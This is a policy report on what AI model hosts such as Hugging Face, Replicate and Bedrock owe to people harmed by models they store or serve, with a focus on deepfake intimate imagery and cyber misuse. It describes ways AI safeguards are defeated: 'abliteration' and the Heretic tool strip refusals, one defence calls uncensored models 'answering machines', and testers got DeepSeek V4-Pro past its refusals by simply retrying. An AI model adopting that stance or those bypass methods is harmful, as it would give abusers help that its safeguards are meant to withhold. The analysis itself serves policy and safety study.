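# The responsibilities of AI model hosts and deployment platforms

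## What model hosts are and what they can control

A model host is a company or other party that stores AI models for others to download, runs them for users, or does both. The best known is Hugging Face, a New York company whose website holds about three million models, most of them trained by others. Hosts seldom decide what a model learns or what anyone asks of it, but they can filter, restrict, log, report and remove. There are roughly three views of what they owe to people harmed by a model they host. The first is that hosts should act only when somebody reports a problem. The second is that they should check models before and while they offer them. The third is that each party's duties should match what it controls. Each view assumes something about what a host can do.

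In this report, a model means its weights, a large set of numbers learned in training, together with the code that loads them. The developer is the party that trained the original model. An open-weights model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download and run. An adapter is a party that modifies an existing model and republishes it.

### Kinds of host

Model repositories grew out of the sites where programmers share code. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) traces this history from SourceForge in 1999 through GitHub in 2008 to Hugging Face, which started in 2016 with chatbots before turning to model sharing. GitHub still hosts models mainly as another kind of software, while Hugging Face built its whole site around them, with datasets, documentation and discussion pages attached.

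Civitai is a marketplace where users upload tuned versions of image models such as Stable Diffusion, and other users download them or use them to make pictures on the site. Gorwa and Veale treat uploading by third parties as the defining feature of a model marketplace, so they exclude Midjourney, an image generator whose users can query the company's models but cannot easily add their own.

A hosted inference service runs models on its own machines and returns the results ("inference" means running a trained model). Replicate, a Californian company, is one such service. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) describes how developers package a model and its code into a container, a self-contained bundle of software, and upload it for Replicate to run.

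Cloud companies sell a similar service, mostly to businesses, from catalogues of models they select. Amazon Bedrock offers Amazon's own models alongside those of other developers, and Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure have equivalent catalogues. A developer generally needs an agreement with the cloud company to list a model, whereas almost anybody can open a Hugging Face account and upload one.

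Hugging Face is far larger than the other open platforms. Gorwa and Veale counted over 300,000 model repositories there in August 2023. By September 2026 it had more than 3 million, along with more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), in which NVIDIA's chief executive announced the purchase agreement. Counts of its apps vary more. Huang gives 1 million, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) gives 1.5 million, and *Your Space is My Zone* found over 930,000 public ones, compared with 25,000 on Replicate and 8,000 on ModelScope, a Chinese platform. The Hugging Face counts may differ because some include private or dormant apps.

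### Storing, serving and routing

Storing a model means keeping its files available for download. The host can't control how the files are used after someone downloads them. Serving a model means running it on machines the host controls and returning its outputs to users. Many companies do both. Of the eleven marketplaces that Gorwa and Veale compared in November 2023, all accepted models from users, and eight also let users query the models on the site. GitHub was one of the three that only stored models.

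A host that serves a model runs every request on its machines, so it can moderate inputs and outputs by checking requests before the model runs and results before the user sees them. A host that only stores the model can do neither. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that there is no shared place from which to monitor open-weights models on private computers, because no network supervisor or commercial service is involved.

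An early controversy at Hugging Face shows how storing a model can be separated from serving it. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher took GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and trained it further on a dataset of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Kilcher used the resulting model to run a bot on that board, where it posted more than 30,000 times, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. Visitors could download it or try it on the page. As Gorwa and Veale recount, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, offered a compromise three days later: the files could stay up with fuller warnings if Kilcher disabled the on-page demo and one-click deployment. Hugging Face would then have continued to store the model but stopped most of the serving. Staff eventually blocked access altogether. These restrictions did not affect the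 bot, which Kilcher had run separately.

Some hosts also forward requests to other companies instead of running the model themselves. A programmer using Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* sends a request to Hugging Face, which either forwards it to one of 17 outside companies, such as Replicate, or handles it on its own service. Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* page states that the company doesn't store the body of a routed request or the response, but keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days. Each outside provider has its own data policy, so a request can pass through two hosts with different rules, and the host the user knows by name may keep no record of what the user asked.

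### One image editor, from developer to user

Qwen-Image-Edit is an open-weights model from Alibaba's Qwen team. It takes a picture and a written instruction, such as a request to change the background, and returns an edited picture. It has 20 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and republish it. The page for the original 2025 version lists 48 add-ons called adapters, 26 further-trained versions, 14 compressed versions and 100 Hugging Face apps that use the model.

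The Qwen team can change the model by training a new version, and it has done so more than once. It does not see what people ask of copies running elsewhere, and it has to train in any refusals before release. Its power to withdraw the model is also limited. If Qwen deleted its own page, people could still download the later 2511 version from Unsloth, a company that republishes models and offers an unmodified mirror under the same licence.

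A developer that wants to know who downloads its model can use gating, which requires users to identify themselves, accept terms or get approval before they can download it. Hugging Face provides the mechanism but leaves the decision to the model's author. It tells users of gated datasets that the authors will receive their username and email address. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, an author can reject a user at any time, even after approval. Rejection stops further downloads but doesn't affect files the user has already downloaded.

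The next party in the chain is an adapter. The Hugging Face user dx8152 published *Qwen-Edit-2509-Multiple-angles*, an add-on for the September 2025 version that can move the virtual camera left, down or closer, or switch to a wide-angle view. It is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file of extra weights that a program loads on top of the original model. Its page showed 152,113 downloads in a month. When some users complained of inconsistent results, dx8152 trained the add-on for longer and uploaded a new file, so an adapter, like a developer, can change its work after publishing it. Adapters can also influence the developer, as when Qwen built several popular community LoRAs into the later 2511 version, which can produce new viewpoints without an add-on.

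This LoRA is harmless, but the same technique can produce an add-on for undressing people in photographs. It can also produce an uncensored model, one altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. Hugging Face, as the repository, stores the base model and the add-on and can take down either. It counts downloads but doesn't see how people use the files afterward.

Most people will never load weights by hand and are more likely to use a Space, a user-built application on Hugging Face that runs a model in the browser. For example, multimodalart's *qwen-image-multiple-angles-3d-camera* does this kind of camera editing, and its author works for Hugging Face. A Space's author writes the code that determines which model runs, whether the app records requests and whether anything checks the images. Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the research group AI Forensics, showed how much an author can see when they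 put up their own image-editing Spaces and logged 1,081 distinct submissions over a week. Their Spaces returned an error message each time instead of an image. Their main concern was non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. In a separate audit, they found that only 3% of popular Spaces had any output moderation in their code.

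Hugging Face supplies the machines and limits how long each visitor can use them. According to its *Spaces ZeroGPU* page, visitors who have not logged in get two minutes of graphics-processor time a day on its shared pool, free account holders get five, and paying subscribers get 40. To enforce the two-minute limit, Hugging Face needs some way to tell anonymous visitors apart, but this does not mean it knows who they are.

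The owner can pause a Space or make it private. But anyone can view and copy the code of a public Space, according to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*, and the copy has a new owner. For example, the user FresherDifference runs a duplicate of someone else's Qwen editing Space on the same shared processors, and the duplicate's main file has since been changed. If the original's owner added a filter or shut it down, the duplicate would keep running unchanged.

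An end user who wants a picture of a product from above has other ways to get one. Replicate's *qwen edit multiangle* runs dx8152's LoRA and lets users control it with four sliders. Users can also download the LoRA and its base model and run them on their own computer, if it is powerful enough. After that, only the user decides what the model does.

### Who holds which power

The entries below describe technical ability. Several of the parties choose not to use a power they have.

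| Party | Change the model | See requests | Block an output | Identify the user | Withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Qwen) | Yes, by releasing new versions | Only on its own service | Only by training in refusals before release | Only through gating | Its own page, not others' copies |
| Adapter (dx8152) | Yes, its own add-on | No | Only through how it trains the add-on | Only through gating | Its own page, not others' copies |
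| Hugging Face, storing | No, it keeps what others upload | No, only downloads | No | Account holders | Any page on its site, not downloaded copies |
| Author of a Space | Chooses the model and settings | Yes, if the code logs them | Yes, in the code | Only if the Space requires sign-in | Its own Space, not duplicates |
| Hugging Face, serving a Space | Not as a rule; the author chooses | Yes, on its own machines | Yes, by adding checks or stopping the Space | Account holders; others only loosely | Any Space |
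| Hosted inference service (Replicate) | Sets what packages it accepts | Yes | Yes | Account holders | Anything on its service |
| Cloud model service (Bedrock) | Can offer customers further training | Yes, within its data terms | Yes | Business customers, rarely their end users | Anything on its service |
| User with a downloaded copy | Yes | Their own | Their own choice | Not applicable | Nobody else can |

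On cloud services, contracts largely determine who can see requests. When a developer delivers a model to Bedrock, Amazon copies it into accounts that only Amazon's staff can enter. The developer therefore has no access to logs, prompts or answers, according to the *Data protection* page of AWS, Amazon's cloud division. This means the host can know much more than the developer about how people use the model. Amazon has since made exceptions. AWS's *Data retention* page describes a setting that lets Amazon share customers' data with the developer, and some models are available only to customers who accept it. Google keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain advanced models on Vertex, including some of Anthropic's Claude models, regardless of the developer's own retention policy. *Beyond Training* concludes that both the developer's rules and the platform's rules apply to these requests.

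### The central asymmetry

Risk arises at three points: training determines what a model can do, modification can add abilities or remove refusals, and users put the model's abilities into practice. A company that only hosts models controls their distribution and, when it runs them for users, the computation, but it has no direct control over training, modification or use. In the table, hosts have the least control over changing the model and the most over withdrawing access.

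That position matters more as traffic concentrates. In 2024, Gorwa and Veale called Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy, and *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) finds that it is approaching an "obligatory passage point" even for models that people run on their own computers. The software that runs models locally now has built-in features for loading them from Hugging Face, and the site has also become central to converting models into the formats that software needs. A host still can't fully block access to a model, because copies circulate and other sites will take a file that one site refuses. How much a host's decision achieves depends partly on the model's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it.

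Because control is divided among so many parties, each can plausibly say that another is responsible. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang warn in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that responsibility can fall "through the cracks" between developers, adapters, hosts and app builders. Their paper, which followed a 2024 workshop of the non-profit Partnership on AI and GitHub, uses non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as an example of what each party can do. Developers can screen training data, adapters can add content filters, hosts can enforce policies against models made to produce NCII, and app builders can add detection and a way to report abuse.

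Sites that carry other people's text and video raised a similar legal problem earlier, and two of the rules used for them recur in arguments about model hosts. A safe harbour protects a host from legal liability for others' material, usually subject to conditions. Notice and action requires a host to assess and act on material once someone reports it. Both assume that the host is not closely involved with the material it carries.

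### Where the asymmetry weakens

Some hosts also develop models. Amazon sells its own models on Bedrock, and AWS reserves the right, on its *Abuse detection* page, to run the same automated classifiers on its own models and other companies'. Nvidia, by Huang's account the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, also offers Qwen's editor on its own site, with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. These companies can hardly claim not to know how models work, though they can't tell from that expertise alone what a stranger's upload contains.

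Hosts can also help users modify models. The camera add-on exists partly because ModelScope let dx8152 train it on the platform's machines without writing code, and Hugging Face has sold a similar product, AutoTrain. Neither host chose what the add-on or model should learn, but both made training cheap and easy. Because the training runs on a host's machines, it is one kind of modification that the host can monitor.

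Hosts choose which individual items to promote. Hugging Face, for example, lists the camera-angle Space as "Featured", with about 2,660 likes. A Hugging Face employee wrote the Space, and it runs on the company's processors, so in this case the company controls nearly everything except the training of the underlying model. Srikumar and colleagues observe that hosts running models for users may have much the same means of oversight as application developers, including monitoring use.

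A host's income varies by product. Hugging Face rents graphics processors to Space owners at hourly prices from $0.40 for a small one to $23.50 for a group of eight, and sells subscribers extra time on the shared pool at $1 for ten minutes. It earns more from these products when people run models more. For routed requests, Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation* states that the company charges the outside provider's price and adds nothing, so any gain comes indirectly, through subscriptions or through keeping developers on the site. Hugging Face also charges no per-download fee for the public models it stores. Anyone who argues that a host profits from a harmful model therefore has to specify which service the model ran on and who paid for the machine.

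## The case for acting only on notice

On the first of the three views, a model host is an intermediary, much like a site that stores other people's code. Developers are responsible for how they train a model, and users for what they do with it. The host's only duty is notice and action, which means it must respond to reports of specific unlawful items but doesn't have to check new uploads or look for similar items.

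### The view in its holders' words

Hosts and open-source groups have mostly argued for this view piece by piece, while asking lawmakers for something narrower. In EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a 2023 position paper, six organisations including GitHub and Hugging Face asked EU lawmakers to confirm that sharing AI components in a public repository doesn't count as placing them on the market. They cited draft EU software laws that exempted public repositories from product distributors' duties. Under those drafts, they wrote, "obligations fall downstream", to the manufacturer that builds a component into a product. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned against regulating open-source projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems".

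This reasoning places responsibility on whoever puts a model into service. It protects a host that stores files, but gives less protection to one that runs a model for the public, which is much closer to deployment. The six organisations seem to have recognised this problem, because they asked separately to be allowed to offer limited demos for research.

GitHub has made a similar case about liability. When the US Supreme Court considered whether the internet provider Cox was liable for its customers' music piracy, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft argued, with Google and others, that liability requires "conscious, culpable conduct", not just awareness or inaction. In March 2026 the Court ruled that providers are not automatically liable for users' copyright infringement. GitHub's *Developer policy update* welcomed the decision as good for "neutral infrastructure that enables lawful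 activity". The standard GitHub argued for would require even less of a host than notice and action does, since a host that ignored a report would not be liable for that alone. In practice GitHub also relies on a copyright safe harbour that requires it to act on notices.

The largest recent statement from industry is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24 that urged the US government not to restrict open-weights models. Twenty-five companies and groups signed at first, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 235 by August 2. The signatories, who include Hugging Face, GitHub and Amazon, concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want more testing and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated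 harm is consistent with acting on notice, but the signatories don't propose what hosts should do or say who else should deal with misuse if developers can't control a released model.

Many of them also have money at stake. Amazon, Microsoft and Hugging Face sell the computing power that people use to run open models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* identified OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all absent at the launch, as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown, though OpenAI and Google later signed.

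Hosts already go further than the notice view requires. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code (Stokel-Walker, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). GitHub has a policy on deepfake non-consensual intimate imagery. Neither company waits for a court or legislature to settle every case, so the dispute is mainly about what hosts should be required to do.

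### Most uses are lawful

People use general-purpose models for many ordinary tasks, and a host that removes a model because some people abuse it also takes it away from everyone else. GitHub has long faced the same problem with security software, where code that exploits a flaw can also help people fix it. In a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, GitHub described its aim as "supporting legitimate and beneficial research while disallowing harmful misuse".

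The argument is convincing for base models. It is much weaker for single-purpose add-ons, because a file trained to produce nude pictures of a particular actress has few lawful uses to protect. It is also weaker when the host runs the model, because the host can refuse one request and still answer the others.

### What a file can show

Nobody can tell from a model's weights how a future user plans to use it. A security tester and a criminal may download the same file. Gorwa and Veale add that a model can "contain" content, as a stored picture does, and also be an open-ended tool, so rules written for pictures fit it badly. GitHub's experience with ordinary code supports some caution. The company argued in *Advocating for developers to the US Copyright Office* (2022) that automatic removal tools produce many false positives because they rarely take account of context. For that reason, GitHub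 routinely puts copyright notices through technical review.

But models are seldom uploaded as bare numbers. A model's page has a name, a description and often sample outputs, and some uploaders state plainly what their model is for. The argument also weakens the case for acting only on notice, because a host that can't judge a file at upload can't judge it any better after a report, unless the report includes evidence of how somebody used it. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself online may have no way to tell which model made it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people who run open models on their own machines can leave out or strip the watermarks that would help trace an image. Many reports will therefore rely on the model's page, which the host could have read for itself.

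A host that serves a model also has the requests to go on.

### Research and private censorship

If a host checks every model before publishing it, a private company decides which research the public can use. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe studies that need a model without safety filters, such as one that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech. They value open models partly because more people can then decide what a model may do. A repository the size of Hugging Face that screened uploads by its own standards would return some of that power to one company.

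Legal duties could make hosts more cautious still. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish a model on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a conference paper may already be liable under the EU's AI Act. A host that shared this liability would have reason to reject any model it had doubts about.

This is a serious drawback, though acting on notice doesn't fully avoid it. A host that receives a complaint still has to decide whether the model stays up, and it can decide badly or in secret. A clear rule applied at upload might be easier to contest than an unexplained removal. Hosts can also take milder measures than a ban. They can ask for gating, or stop running a model but keep storing it, as Hugging Face first proposed for the 4chan model. A researcher who loses the on-page demo can still download the weights.

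### The cost to small hosts

Checking uploads takes staff, software and legal advice, which a large company can afford more easily than a volunteer project. EleutherAI and its co-signatories made this argument about developers, objecting that a draft duty to run a quality management system would require dedicated staff with legal and technical knowledge. EleutherAI itself had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group without a legal entity. They predicted that such duties would concentrate AI development further. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the related point that US rules could favour closed systems if they penalise open ones.

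The same thing could plausibly happen to hosts. If only Hugging Face could afford the checks, even more traffic would move there. But this supports lighter duties for small hosts and does little to excuse Hugging Face, the largest host, which Nvidia has agreed to buy. The 2023 position paper proposed similarly tiered duties for developers, with basic requirements for every large general-purpose model on the market and heavier ones for models in commercial use or above some threshold.

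Acting on notice also takes work, since somebody has to read the reports and reject the bad ones. A company that serves models to the public usually has equipment and income that a volunteer archive lacks, so it can't cite a lack of resources as the archive can.

### Marginal risk

It remains unclear how much harm a host could prevent by doing more. Kapoor and colleagues, who include staff of Hugging Face and GitHub, approach the question through marginal risk, meaning the risk of deliberate misuse that a model adds beyond what closed models and older technology such as web search already pose. If a model adds little risk, a host prevents little harm by screening it out. The AI Alliance, an open-source AI group, has urged the US standards agency NIST to take the same approach.

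The assessment has six steps. For digitally altered NCII, the 2024 paper works through them as follows:

1. Name the threat. Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know and of public figures.
2. Establish the risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot running older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
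3. List the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Open models let someone train a version on a specific person, and non-experts can then use it easily.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally impossible. A crackdown on the distribution of models tailored to NCII, however, is "feasible and warranted".
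6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Better safeguards on future models, for instance, won't stop people from misusing the ones already in circulation.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They judged the added risk low for automated vulnerability detection (using software to find security flaws) because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with an open model. This judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. They also found that six of seven earlier misuse studies left out parts of the risk analysis.

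The test therefore favours the notice view only in some cases. It gives a host little reason to screen out a model that only repeats what is freely available, but it supports action against tailored NCII models before any victim complains. Its inventors also warn that it can't settle release decisions alone, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for unforeseen dangers.

The cybersecurity half of the 2024 assessment is out of date. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports tests on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks. The best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Refusals did little to stop the testers, who got DeepSeek V4-Pro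 to comply by trying again a few times when it declined a task. On tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, likewise found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In August, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. However, in joint UK and US tests described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind leading US models at turning browser flaws into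 working attacks. Its safeguards didn't block the attempts.

An open model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. A current open model adds a great deal compared with web search or the security tools of 2024, but compared with an equally capable closed model, it mainly adds freedom from monitoring and account bans. Those controls can also fail, and Kapoor and colleagues cautioned against assuming that closed models are safe.

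Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, keep the comparison with existing tools but also want developers to test what an attacker could get from a modified model, since it may do things the released version refuses. They warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable. Notices are poorly suited to catching this because each concerns a single item. Tse and colleagues call distribution platforms the "natural point" for access controls once the weights are released. Developers such as Z.ai and hosts each have an interest in leaving this work to the other.

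A 2026 commentary in Lawfare draws the opposite lesson from the same progress. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should strengthen computer security instead. This is probably right about determined attackers but less persuasive about everyone else, and delaying access by even a few months gives defenders time to prepare.

### The defence of uncensored models

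In July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to Stokel-Walker. Abliteration disables a small part of a model's internals that determines whether it refuses a request. Andrew Arditi and colleagues identified that part in 2024. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the refusal-removal tool Heretic, regards refusals as censorship. "It turns a model into an answering machine," Weidmann told Stokel-Walker. "That's it." On this defence, a model that answers everything isn't built for abuse or any other particular purpose, and only the thief does wrong if a thief and a security tester get the same answers from it.

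The defence fits Hugging Face's policy, which depends on what a model's maker designed it to do, but it works less well when the maker advertises a purpose. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader, Audnai, had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Yet in November Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 derivative on the site whose page described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that it had produced working keyloggers and ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one and not the others. Even these labels leave some doubt about a model's purpose, because companies hire people to attack their own systems, but they give a host a reason to ask.

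Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, raises a different objection. He argues that although determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, letting anyone download the finished model gives many more people access to it. Tse and colleagues likewise argue that once one capable team removes the refusals and republishes the model, ordinary users need no expertise. Weidmann's defence concerns the model's purpose, so it doesn't address this wider access.

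Most people don't own enough computing power to run the largest open models, so a stored copy of an uncensored GLM-5.3 may be of little use to someone with a laptop. A host that serves the same model supplies that computing power and generates every answer, so it can hardly claim that it only stores someone else's file.

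## The case for checking models before and while they are offered

On the second view, a host should look for foreseeable abuse of the models it offers without waiting for a report. Abuse is foreseeable if the host could expect it from a model's page, from a simple test or from what people did with similar models. Supporters of this view propose different measures. Thorn, a non-profit that builds software for detecting child sexual abuse material, wants hosts to assess models before offering them. AI Forensics favours automatic tests of apps already running. Bao Kham Chau and George He, who published an article on audio deepfakes in 2025, would make the companies that control AI infrastructure liable by default for its misuse.

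Responding to complaints works only if somebody is able and willing to complain. People who download a model to make sexual images of children won't report it, and other people often lack the evidence. Anyone who reports a model to Civitai has to show that the model itself generated the offending content, as Portnoff and Simpson explain in *Safety by Design* (2025), Thorn's first annual report on AI companies' progress.

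### The landlord argument

Chau and He begin with a 2019 fraud in which criminals cloned an executive's voice and persuaded the head of a British energy firm to transfer €220,000. They argue that laws aimed at users miss the companies that made such fakes possible. Few companies can afford to train and run the largest models, and most customers rent access from these companies, which Chau and He call "landlords of creativity". A landlord controls who enters the building, and American law requires landlords to keep rented homes habitable. They conclude that such companies "should be liable in most cases of generative AI misuse", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Audio deepfakes and the regulation of the landlords of creativity* (2025).

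A landlord could reduce this liability by limiting anonymous users to features it has tested thoroughly for misuse, although it might still owe damages in a civil case. For registered, paying customers, it could keep a record linking each request to its output, which would shift the main responsibility to the customer. If a request involved a public figure, the landlord would also have to warn the customer, notify the public figure and keep the output for longer.

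The duty to act arises when a landlord knew or should have known of a harm and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. "Should have known" matters because it stops a company from escaping responsibility by not looking. Once somebody reports misuse involving a private individual, Chau and He expect the landlord to remove the content and also make sure its service can't produce it again.

The analogy fits a company that serves its own models much better than it fits a repository. Chau and He's main examples are OpenAI and Microsoft, and they single out such companies as landlords because they choose the training data, hold the weights and set the safety rules. Hugging Face does none of this for models that strangers upload. Chau and He also exempt organisations that train models without making money from them, such as Meta with Llama, but this doesn't settle what a separate company owes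 when it hosts such a model. And the duty to keep a home habitable protects tenants, whereas the victim of a deepfake has usually never used the service.

Senator Margaret Wood Hassan nevertheless cited Chau and He in a letter to Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, on July 30, 2026. Writing on behalf of Democrats on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked what review an image-editing Space went through before it became public. Her footnote describes Chau and He as expecting reasonable steps "upon learning of harmful activity", which is narrower than "should have known" and fairly close to notice and action.

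### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Chau and He borrow part of their argument from the economics of tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued that tort law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the duty to prevent harm on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent it most cheaply. That party may not be the one most to blame, but the law must be able to enforce the duty against it, or the duty won't change what it does.

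Suppose a woman finds a fake nude picture of herself that somebody made with an add-on for a foreign company's image model. The developer could have reduced the risk in every copy of the model before release, for instance by keeping sexual images out of the training data. The developer may well be the party that can most easily prevent abuse that the base model can produce without an add-on. But it can't recall copies or foresee every add-on, and a court in the victim's country may struggle to enforce a judgment against it.

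The person who adapted the model could have prevented the harm simply by not making the add-on, but if nobody can identify them, the threat of liability does little to deter them. The same is often true of the person who made the picture. The victim can do the least, because it is nearly impossible to keep every photograph of oneself off the internet, and she may learn of the add-on only after the harm, if at all.

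The host has a known address, some money and a copy of the file. It can read an add-on's page once and prevent misuse by everyone who would have downloaded the add-on. If the name or sample images show what the add-on is for, the host can probably prevent misuse with the least effort of any party the law can reach.

A check has to be worth its cost. If checking an upload costs $1 and one upload in 5,000 is an abusive add-on, the host spends $5,000 for each one it finds, before counting the lawful uploads it blocks by mistake. If it checks only image add-ons, and one in 100 of those is abusive, the cost falls to $100 for each one found. These figures are invented, but they show why a host would begin with the riskiest types of model instead of treating all three million models alike. The benefit of a check also depends on the model's marginal risk.

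When a file has no description or a base model has many lawful uses, the host is often not the party that can most easily prevent harm. Such models are harder to judge, and blocking them does more harm to other users. The developer is better placed to change the model, and an app's author is better placed to filter the model's output. A volunteer archive may find any kind of check a burden.

Chau and He expect their proposals to cost companies little, because many already keep logs for debugging. Civitai's experience suggests that proper moderation costs more. The company told Portnoff and Simpson that moderation tools had taken up about a quarter of its development time and nearly 20% of its payroll over the past year.

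### Reach, promotion and promises

A determined abuser may be able to train an add-on alone, but a public host can distribute it to thousands of people who couldn't make one themselves. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published in July 2025, describes dozens of models on the site that their makers had explicitly designed for pornographic images of female celebrities. Much of the material came from an effort to preserve Civitai's collection after Civitai banned deepfakes of real people, and a public search tool helped people find models of a particular celebrity. A few accounts had uploaded a large share of the material, so a host that checked for such models could find many of them by examining those accounts. The case also shows how easily files that one host bans can move to another.

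Hosts can add to this reach by promoting what they carry. Bouchaud and Semenzin accuse Hugging Face of helping users compare and optimise tools for making NCII. They tested nine image-editing Spaces from the top of the site's default ranking, and seven undressed a woman in a picture when asked. Choosing what to show first and giving visitors free computing time go well beyond storing a file, though a high ranking doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew what a Space could do, and charging for general computing isn't the same as charging for abuse. The ranking is also an obvious order in which the host could test its apps.

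A host that publishes a prohibition may also lead people to rely on it. Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent". A parent, business customer or regulator who reads that might reasonably assume that somebody enforces it, and take fewer precautions. Yet Transformer found that a model for making sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress had been on the site for almost five months. Hugging Face asked people to report such content. After Transformer sent it a list of links, it removed some of the models but left others up, and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded many of them.

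This is a fairly weak argument about reliance, because few victims will have read a host's content policy, let alone changed their behaviour because of it. A law that punished hosts for publishing rules would also encourage them to publish none. The policy works better as evidence that the company foresaw the problem. A lead AI Forensics researcher, quoted in Hassan's letter, makes the related point that lacking "the means or will to moderate" tools should not excuse a company from responsibility for their "predictable outcomes".

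### What the safety-by-design principles ask of hosts

Safety by design means planning for misuse while building a product instead of adding protections after something goes wrong. In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that promotes responsible technology, announced safety-by-design principles to prevent the use of generative AI for child sexual abuse. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) turns them into detailed recommendations, which Civitai, Hugging Face and several other companies helped to write.

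Thorn and its co-authors want hosts to ban models that generate child sexual abuse material and let users report them. Where possible, a host should also test each generative model before offering it. If it can't test a model, it should require the developer to fill in a child-safety section on the model's page, then use the answers to decide whether to accept the model. The host should reject the worst models and hold back others until somebody has reduced the risk.

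When a model is impractical to fix, Thorn recommends offering it only as a hosted service, where the company can filter requests and nobody can download the weights. Hugging Face at first proposed the reverse for the 4chan model, which was to disable hosted use but leave the weights available for download. Thorn's approach gives the host more control, but only if the host filters requests.

Testing whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material is legally difficult, because producing an illegal image can be a crime even for a tester. Thorn suggests connecting the model directly to a classifier, a program that scores the output without displaying it. Testers can also check separately for adult sexual content and for realistic images of children, since a model that can produce both may be able to combine them. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*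 describes measures, introduced in the UK in November 2025, that would let the government authorise selected organisations to test models directly.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also wrote a voluntary safety protocol with Thorn that names model hosting services among its audiences. Thorn (2025) announced it in December 2025. In January 2026, a member of parliament asked about making the protocol mandatory for developers. The minister Kanishka Narayan made no commitment but replied that "no option is off the table" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

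### Who signed, and what they have done

*All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists the ten companies that signed the original principles: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which runs an image-generation service, joined in July 2024. Civitai was the only open model marketplace to sign in its own name, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft also host other developers' models and Microsoft owns GitHub. Hugging Face helped write the recommendations but was not among the signatories in the 2025 annual report.

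Civitai reported the most about hosting. Between April 2024 and April 2025, it removed 258 models optimised for making child sexual abuse material and blocked 380 attempts to upload such models, according to Portnoff and Simpson. Once Civitai confirms that a model is abusive, it records the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. It then blocks matching uploads and searches its collection daily for copies. Civitai typically identifies these models through user reports, so much of this progress is a thorough form of notice and action.

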